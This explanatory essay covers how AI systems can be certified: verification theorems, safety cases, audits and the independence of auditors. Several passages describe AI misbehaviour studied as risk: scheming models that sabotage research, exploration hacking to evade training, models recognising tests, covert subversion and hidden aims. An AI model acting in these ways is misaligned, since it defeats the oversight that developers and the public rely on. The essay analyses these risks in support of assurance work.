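According to one theorem, a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ordinary neural networks, the theorem relies on an earlier proof that checking whether a network has certain properties is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory, a theorem from 1953 rules out any procedure that always gives the right answer. Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't apply to today's language models, because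 they have limited memory and precision.

The other theorem concerns evidence. A tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that respond identically to all of them. A tester who has only the responses must give both systems the same verdict, so the procedure either certifies a misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects an aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

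That proof works for testers who see only responses, although the paper's own definition gives the procedure access to the system itself. In Agarwal's illustration, a system consists of a single number between 0 and 1. It answers "1" to any input above that number and "0" to the rest, and it counts as aligned if the number is at most 0.05. Systems with the numbers 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who sees only responses can't tell them apart without trying an input in that range.

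But anybody who can open the system and read its number can tell whether it is aligned. Even a tester who can't look inside but knows the limit could try the input 0.05. If the system answers "1", its number is below 0.05 and it is aligned. If it answers "0", the tester rejects it, which is a mistake only if the number is exactly 0.05. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that looking inside a model could help, although real language models have billions of numbers that nobody can yet read in this way, so the problem is still hard in practice.

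Both results are also about the worst case. They show that any fast procedure will misjudge some system, but not how often this happens or whether the model a certifier is examining is one of the hard ones. A certifier could misjudge a few contrived systems and still have a very low false pass rate for the models that companies build.

A certifier can also do without completeness, since its certificates can be informative even if it refuses half of all safe systems. The proven result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. On the stated assumptions, no fast procedure can sort every conceivable system, for every possible input, without ever making a mistake in either direction, and no working certifier promises to do so.

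Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees are still possible, and tested one on a small network with two inputs. A method that never certifies falsely proved that the network's output stayed above a set limit across 49% of the intended region, but it returned no verdict for 64% or more of the region. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the limit everywhere, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

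Several kinds of claim therefore remain open to a certifier, and each needs different support.

| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One demonstration | Whether it will |
| The output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range | A mathematical proof, for small networks and simple programs | Inputs outside the range |
| In uses like those tested, the failure rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence | n independent trials without a failure | Different uses, later versions, recognised tests |
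| A skilled team couldn't bypass the safeguards in 40 hours | The team's attempt | Better teams, longer attempts |
| The model will never cause harm in any circumstances | No finite set of tests | Everything |

A certifier can sometimes obtain a proof by making the claim about a simpler program around the model instead of the model itself. Nobody can prove that the language model inside DoseCheck will never suggest ten times the right dose of morphine. But the vendor could add a short conventional program that blocks any suggestion above a fixed maximum for each drug. An engineer could prove that this program never lets a higher dose through, whatever the language model produces and whether or not it has recognised a test.

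The proof would cover only doses above the maximum, and a lower dose could still kill a frail patient. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may differ from the real product. If somebody typed the wrong maximum for morphine into the table, the program would enforce it without fail, so a pharmacist still needs to check the table.

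## From evidence to a verdict: safety cases

DoseCheck's vendor may have several kinds of good evidence, such as a proof about its dose limits, trials on old prescriptions and a record of how well pharmacists catch mistakes. No single item shows that at most one wrong dose per 100,000 prescriptions will reach a patient. The vendor needs an argument that connects the evidence to that claim, which engineers in industries such as aviation and rail call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

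The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims that would together make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence and usually some assumptions. A careful writer also lists defeaters, facts that would undermine a step of the argument. If a witness claims to have recognised a thief at night, one defeater is that the street lamp was broken.

### A small case for DoseCheck

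A DoseCheck suggestion harms a patient only if the product suggests a wrong dose and a pharmacist then approves it. Suppose it suggests a wrong dose at most once per 1,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists approve at most one in 100 of those wrong doses. At most one prescription in 100,000 will then go wrong, which is the limit in the vendor's claim.

To support the two smaller figures, the vendor runs DoseCheck on 3,000 old prescriptions and finds no wrong suggestions. It also plants 300 wrong suggestions among genuine ones, and pharmacists catch them all. By the rule of three, these results give 95% upper bounds of one in 1,000 for the rate of wrong suggestions and one in 100 for the rate at which pharmacists miss them. But the results support the top claim only if three other claims are also true, so the case has five sub-claims.

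| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoseCheck suggests a wrong dose at most once per 1,000 prescriptions like those in the trial | 3,000 trials without an error | Many of the prescriptions were near copies | A count against a limit |
| The specialists who marked the trial would have noticed a wrong dose | Other specialists re-marked a sample | Both groups used the same outdated handbook | Partly a count, partly judgement |
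| Pharmacists approve at most one in 100 planted errors | They caught all 300 | They knew about the test | A count against a limit |
| Real errors are no harder to spot than planted ones | A comparison with errors by earlier versions | Real errors look more plausible | Judgement |
| Prescriptions in 2027 will resemble those in the trial | The hospital's records and plans | A new drug comes into wide use | Judgement |

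The independent criterion is the limit of one in 100,000 in the top claim. The limits for DoseCheck and the pharmacists follow from it by arithmetic, although the vendor could have divided the risk differently, for example into one in 500 and one in 200. Judgement is needed mainly in the last two rows, because counting last year's prescriptions cannot show for certain what next year's will be like.

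A direct test of the same claim would take about 300,000 prescriptions without an error, whereas this safety case uses 3,300 observations. The vendor avoids nearly all of that testing by relying on assumptions. If real errors are much harder to spot than planted ones, for example, the direct test would probably reveal the problem, but the safety case wouldn't.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the case's five sub-claims, and their doubts about them are unrelated. The chance that all five are true is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a nearly one-in-four chance that at least one is false. With ten sub-claims, the chance that all are true falls to 60%, and with 20 it falls to 36%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the reviewers would need to be about 99% confident in each.

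The chance that DoseCheck meets its limit may be higher than 77%, because the top claim can be true even if a sub-claim is false. For example, DoseCheck might suggest a wrong dose once per 800 prescriptions while pharmacists catch every error. The 77% measures only how far this argument supports the claim. It also depends on the reviewers' opinions, so it is much less reliable than a measured failure rate.

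The calculation changes if the sub-claims share an assumption. In the extreme case, all five are true if the assumption is true and false if it isn't, so the reviewers' confidence in the whole case is 95%, the same as in each part. They should then put most of their effort into checking that assumption. A greater danger is an assumption that everybody took for granted. Suppose the trials and the planted errors all came from the hospital's archive, and the reviewers' 95% figures are right only if the archive is typical. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, the support for the whole case falls from 77% to 70%.

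Shared assumptions are a bigger problem when a developer relies on one argument as a backup for another. Suppose a developer has two separate arguments that its model won't sabotage anything, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both assume the model can't recognise a test, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the chance that both are wrong is more than 5%.

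### The British sketches

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has worked with other researchers on sketches of safety cases, which set out arguments a developer could make about AI systems that may not exist yet. AISI reasoned that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Tests of ability were therefore enough to argue that those models were safe in that respect. More capable models need a different argument, such as that safeguards would stop the model if it tried to do harm, or that the model wouldn't try.

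It is hard to argue that a capable model won't try to cause harm. An earlier paper, *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, sketChes a safety case for models that hide their aims, but states that the sketch lacks crucial details a strong case would need. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) gave more detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

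People may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so the company in the sketch trains its agent through debates. One player breaks an answer down into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge decides the outcome, and the rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy. The safety case then has four main claims:

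1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays below a limit, written ε, while the company uses the system, because training continues.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model avoids trying certain good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe it as a major gap, acknowledging that they have no reliable way to rule it out. Their view that it is the main way training could go wrong is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the box for evidence blank.

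The second claim depends on the quality of human judgement. Researchers could test judges in trial debates, but Buhl and colleagues don't know what level of systematic error would be "low enough". The claim also requires that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't alter the final answer, and they leave the evidence box for this blank too. That gap may matter less for safety, because in their preferred kind of debate the system would give no answer to an unstable question.

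For the fourth claim, they assume that the agent chooses and coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions before a reset and one in 10,000 is wrong. The developer would then have to show that no set of ten actions could cause an unacceptable outcome. If just a few errors could do great harm, the third claim would also fail, because retraining would come too late.

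They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for alignment this way. Even if researchers filled every gap, a developer would still have to choose a value for ε and say which outcomes are unacceptable.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. So for now, the proposal would require something less than a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that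 the guidelines also don't cover the use of a model inside the company or its release.

Several of the guidelines would give the documents some force. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety argument and each could veto the run. A run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express reports that developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that would block a run. Such a threshold would be an independent criterion if the company fixed it before training began, though each company would choose its own.

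In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the list far better than current practice but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He has a point, because a company could take every precaution on a list without showing how much risk remains. The guidelines do ask developers to consider the remaining risk, but a safety case would have to compare that risk with some limit.

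By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. It also engaged Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, to assess four claims that complement those cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, reproduces them:

- Training did not encourage subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations do not bring it out.
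- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Any of these claims could be shown to be false, which makes them an improvement on "the model is safe". But they aren't independent. If OpenAI couldn't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of recorded attempts would be much weaker evidence that no model had tried. Apollo therefore needs to settle the claim about detection before it gives much weight to that absence.

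### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

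Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He also said that writing the case had become a box-ticking exercise. In a 2013 speech, published online by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he added that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not prompted alarm.

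The review also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many. Buhl and colleagues also leave work unfinished, but they show it as blank boxes that every reader can see.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known general criticism of safety cases in her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, published during an American debate about whether to adopt them for offshore drilling. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her argument, writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore contrary evidence. They may also start writing after the design is finished, when faults are expensive to fix.

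A developer that has already announced a release date has an especially strong incentive to write this kind of case. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same worry about AI. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some of the other criticisms, consider this one credible.

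Leveson also claimed that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singled out this "bold statement" as the reason Leveson's paper had attracted so much attention. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation. Researchers would have to compare similar installations with and without safety cases to learn what safety cases contribute.

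The Nimrod loss is also weaker evidence against safety cases than it first appears, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe. His findings do support Leveson's account of how people behave when they think they already know the answer.

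A company can also spend its effort on documents instead of safety. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "paperwork culture". David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models, left the company in 2026. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his warning that OpenAI was taking less care than he thought necessary as it hurried between launches. His complaint about the company's culture doesn't show that any particular report was wrong, but a good safety report can't make up for a lack of care elsewhere.

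### Making a biased case harder to write

One reply to Leveson is to have somebody else attack the case. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. The Nimrod's independent adviser shows that appointing an outsider isn't enough. Much depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see and whether anyone must listen. A hospital could also pay a second team to argue from the same evidence that DoseCheck will exceed its limit, so that a reader could compare the two cases.

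Another reply is to write down the defeaters before collecting the evidence. One defeater for the DoseCheck case is that pharmacists become complacent after months of correct suggestions. The vendor could promise to repeat the test after six months. If pharmacists then approved five of the 300 planted errors, or one in 60, the argument would support a limit of only about one in 60,000, and the vendor could no longer use it to claim one in 100,000. A biased writer would have trouble explaining this away, because everyone would already know which result counted against the case.

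A list of defeaters covers only the problems that somebody has thought of. Buhl and colleagues include a separate claim that they have missed no important problem with their ideal form of debate, to be supported by evidence that enough people have looked for one, though how many is enough is again a judgement. Writing a safety case can still be useful to the writer. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from helping researchers think more clearly. He says that writing them drew his attention to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

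The certifier also needs to set its standard of proof before reading the case, because the verdict can depend on it. English civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. With 77% support, the DoseCheck case would meet the civil standard but fail a standard of 90%.

Writers can also meet a fixed standard by exaggerating their confidence in each sub-claim. If they claim 99% instead of 95%, support for the DoseCheck case rises from 77% to 95% without any new evidence. Reviewers can check for this over time, because many sub-claims prove true or false long before any disaster would occur. If a vendor has claimed 95% confidence in 100 sub-claims and 20 have turned out to be false, buyers should put less trust in its next figure.

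### Whether a safety case supplies the criterion

A certifier can't use a safety case to determine how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as equivalent to "does not pose unacceptable risk", which is a reasonable definition but leaves open what makes a risk unacceptable. If the developer decides that for itself, a reader learns almost nothing about the model, even from a valid safety case.

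Once somebody has set a limit, though, a safety case helps turn it into testable criteria. DoseCheck's limit of one in 100,000 became a limit on wrong suggestions and another on pharmacists' mistakes, and a few thousand observations could show that either had been exceeded. Where nobody has set a limit, an honest writer must leave a visible gap, such as a symbol without a number. Readers benefit only if they can see the case itself, because a certificate marked "supported by a safety case" shows neither the gaps nor anything else in the case.

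OpenAI's latest proposal leaves a gap of this kind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and that the criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI published its own models' text-prediction scores, but outsiders can't verify them. A capability level would determine when a company has to make its case, but somebody would still have to decide how often the monitoring may miss dangerous behaviour and how confident the company must be that the monitoring stays within that limit.

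## Carrying out the audit and keeping the auditor independent

A safety case is only as reliable as its facts, which come from the company that wants to release the product. An outside auditor checks them. She would ask whether DoseCheck's vendor really ran 3,000 trials, whether it left out any that went badly, and whether the pharmacists knew about the test. She can't find out unless the vendor gives her access, and she will report what she finds only if she can risk upsetting the vendor.

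### An audit from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI companies, in which a third party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later invited in. They know auditing well, but their employers stand to gain if more of it is done.

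The company and the auditor first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead people about the company's risks. A company may sell a well-guarded chatbot while its own staff use a version with far fewer restrictions. It may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. Thieves may copy the model from a badly protected training system and run it without the guardrails that the auditor tested. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this wider view, using access to companies' most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. But a hospital that buys one product still needs a result for that product, as PIP's patients did for their implants.

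The plan has auditors judge a company against three criteria, which are its own policies, the law and the best practice of its industry. It also lets auditors choose their own metrics instead of only confirming results on the company's metrics. This freedom is valuable only if auditors write down their metrics before they see any results.

The auditor then needs access to the model and the company's records. She may want to test the model with its safeguards switched off, to learn what it could do if they failed. She may also want to read training records, incident reports and the minutes of meetings on release decisions. Companies have good reasons to be careful with such material, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. To reduce that risk, the auditor can work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop. But the company shouldn't be able to watch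 the tests, or it could prepare its next model for them. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

During testing, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, adds new ones, and checks that the model she received is the one customers use. She may face far more material than anyone could read. METR and Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong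 or overconfident. Relying on the agents weakens the report's findings, but readers know to allow for this because the investigators disclosed it.

Auditors use interviews to learn what the documents leave out. A company's records may show that an executive approved every release, while her assistant remembers that she had ten minutes to read each file. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

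Before publication, the company reads a draft and can correct factual errors, such as a report that the model completed 53 tasks when it completed 35. But the company can also use this review to ask for softer wording, such as "limited" in place of "serious". If the auditor records every requested change, others can tell which requests corrected errors and which tried to soften the findings.

Companies also want time to repair what the auditor found. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included this in its September principles for outside assessors. The request is reasonable when criminals could use the fault. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, readers never learn that the company had missed a serious fault. AB 1405, California's new law on AI auditors, partly addresses this problem by requiring audit reports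 to set out remedies for the deficiencies the auditor identified.

The report should give the scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of confidence. The public often gets a shortened version. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but they know that METR put its reputation at risk by making it.

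### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's findings. An auditor who spent three weeks with a model might write "we found no serious problems", and so might one who spent three years inside the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
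| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | Nearly everything the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training records, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, any decision, all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
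| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way of cheating |

Suppose a company secretly trains a dangerous model in a second data centre. An AAL-1 auditor wouldn't find out, because she relies on what the company tells her about its training. At AAL-2 she would probably miss it too, unless one of her samples happened to include it. An AAL-3 auditor should notice that the company owns more computing power than its declared projects could have used. At AAL-4 she should notice even if the company had forged its records, because she would have evidence from the chips. Brundage and colleagues had arms control in mind for AAL-4, and think the United States and China might need it to check on each other.

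In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was achievable and that they expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of the year. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two levels were out of reach, both for technical reasons and because no company was prepared to give auditors the access they required. Nobody had a dependable way to account for all of a company's computing power, which an AAL-3 auditor needs to rule out secret training. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident records throughout the company's systems and chips that produce proof of what they have been running. A promising method for keeping the company's and the auditor's secrets from each other during a test had worked only on small systems that no customer used. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027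 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain.

They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, though they also called these figures very uncertain. The price alone would hardly stop a company that spends billions on computing. Such a company is probably more concerned about losing months of senior employees' time and risking a leak.

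The levels grade an auditor's access and effort. More of both probably means fewer mistakes, but nobody has yet measured how many fewer, so a buyer can't convert "AAL-2" into a false pass rate. A high level also can't make up for a vague criterion. An AAL-4 auditor might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed its policy of "considering" every risk, without showing that it had reduced any of them.

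### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Deep access is of little use if the auditor doesn't want to report what she sees. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these arrangements for some factories and test how much honest reporting depends on who hires the auditor. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

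Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing scheme that ran during 2009 and 2010. The others went on hiring auditors as before. In the new scheme, each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of factories, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

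Under the old arrangements, auditors' readings of particulates (soot and dust from a chimney) clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if every factory the auditors reported did exceed it, they had passed at least 52 of every 59 offenders, or about 88%. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

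Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same period, and they too were more truthful when the factory wasn't their client. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest people. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

The scheme simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It would be rash to adopt only the cheapest change for AI and expect the same result.

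### What could serve as a back-check for AI

The engineers in Gujarat could measure the soot coming out of a chimney, and the auditors knew that someone might soon do so. The economists also needed those measurements to discover that the old audits were false, because the auditors' paperwork had looked normal. If a government assigned AI auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, someone would still need a way to find out when they were wrong.

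Some of an auditor's claims are fairly easy to check. If she reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of computer, a second team can try to get it to do so, and one success proves the auditor wrong. A second team can also repeat a random sample of her tests and interviews. This would expose an auditor who had invented results or skipped the work, which was the main trouble in Gujarat, but not a mistake built into the test, because both teams would make it.

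An overseer could also test auditors, as GAO tested Energy Star, by sending them models with planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues have shown how to build such models. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so an auditor who catches 90% of the planted faults may catch far fewer of the accidental ones.

A regulator can run a slower check on an auditor by counting how often people quickly get past guardrails the auditor had judged to be strong.

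None of these methods shows whether a model has hidden aims that it will act on once in ten million uses. Auditors' answers to that question can't be checked against a direct measurement, as they could be for emissions from a chimney. Assigning and paying auditors centrally would therefore remove a reason to lie without revealing how often honest auditors are mistaken. Auditors could at least make their mistakes easier to catch by sharing their results. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants evaluators to do this so that others can judge the quality of their work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

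### Shopping for an auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can switch to another if it dislikes the verdict. Suppose every auditor works honestly but wrongly passes 20% of unsafe systems, and the developer of an unsafe system may try several auditors and publish only the result it likes. The chance that four independent auditors all refuse the system is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the developer has a 59% chance of getting at least one certificate. With ten auditors, that chance rises to 89%.

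Shopping for an auditor makes the certificate less useful to everyone. If safe systems pass 95% of the time, a pass from one assigned auditor would raise the hospital's confidence in the system from 80% to 95%. When developers can try four times and hide the failures, a certificate raises it only to about 87%. If the hospital could see that the four results were three refusals and a pass, its confidence should fall below 1%.

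The calculation assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If they all use the same test, a system that fails one audit will probably fail the others, so the developer gains less by shopping around. But a developer may not have to rely on chance, because it can read the auditors' methods and choose a lenient auditor from the start.

Publishing every audit would remove most of the benefit a developer gets from commissioning several and releasing only the good ones. Drug companies used to be able to do this with trials, until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would accept only trials registered in advance. An AI auditor could similarly announce each audit before it starts, so that people would notice if the report never appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to reward a friendly auditor with a better contract.

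Critics of AI audits mention credit rating more than any other example. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate how safe these were. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at an agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more accommodating rival. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

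Shopping can't explain all of those errors. The agencies also made similar assumptions about house prices, so even an agency with no fear of losing clients might have been badly wrong. AI auditors could fail in the same way if they all trusted the same benchmark, even if they were well paid and independent.

After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to the riskiest kinds of new securities. The final law left the decision to the financial regulator, which never adopted the idea. Companies that sell securities still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. California's November proposals to consider assigning verifiers to AI developers may meet similar resistance.

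### The dispute over competing verifiers

Some people want auditors to compete, but only to achieve outcomes set by the government. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, one of California's four experts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed making AI companies buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government would take away the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures move too slowly to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

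Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, promotes a version in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations, as they are in SB 813. Companies that choose to take part get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that verifiers could keep the facts about a system separate from the political choice of what to do about them. He also told CNBC (2026) that verifiers without government oversight could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

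Keller Scholl, an economist who trained at the research institute RAND, thinks that verifiers would compete by being lenient even if the government licensed them. A verifier that asks for more than the government's minimum takes more of its clients' time and money, and they can leave for one that doesn't. The credit rating agencies had government approval too, but the punishment for careless ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers at once. Scholl adds that buyers may not insist on strict verifiers either. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because she could be hurt in a fire, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator could penalise its clients. Scholl points out that under Fathom's, it could do little except refuse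 the certificate and lose the income.

His argument is strongest for rare disasters, where a verifier could collect fees for a decade before anyone noticed its leniency. For faults that turn up within weeks, a regulator could count the certified systems that failed and withdraw the verifier's licence the same year. So Freedman and Scholl disagree partly about which harms verifiers would mostly deal with.

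Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random, but thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. Random assignment would end competition for clients' favour, but verifiers could still compete if the government gave more work, or higher pay, to those whose results best matched back-checks. Auditors in Gujarat had an incentive of that kind in the second year. This would depend on good back-checks, so it too would work better for common faults than for rare ones.

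Someone also has to oversee the verifiers between disasters. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditors approved the energy company's misleading accounts. The board inspects accounting firms by re-examining some of their audits and can bar a firm from auditing. Scholl is less impressed by the penalties financial auditors face when they fail, and notes that an accountant of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

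Licensed verifiers are central to the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in Congress in July. According to CNBC, Fathom helped draft the bill and OpenAI supports the provision on verifiers. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards a system of licensed verifiers.

People who want compulsory audits disagree about what compulsion would achieve. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan believes strong legal requirements can stop companies from staging tests for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy a law. Both could be right, because a law can force a company to undergo an audit without making its staff interested in the result.

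### Who may audit, and who pays

AB 1405 is the first American law on who may audit AI. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The registry is due to open in 2027. Mondaq lists the rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity.
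- She may not evaluate her own earlier work.
- An auditing firm may not use someone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the matter under audit.

Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for violations. If an audited system harms someone in 2031, a court could therefore examine what the auditor saw in 2029.

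Two of the oldest conflicts of interest remain. The client's fee is plainly a financial interest, but a law about who may "offer, sell, or conduct" audits evidently leaves clients to choose and pay their auditors. The 12-month rule covers people who move from the company to the auditor, but an auditor who hopes to work for the company later may be just as tempted to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions.

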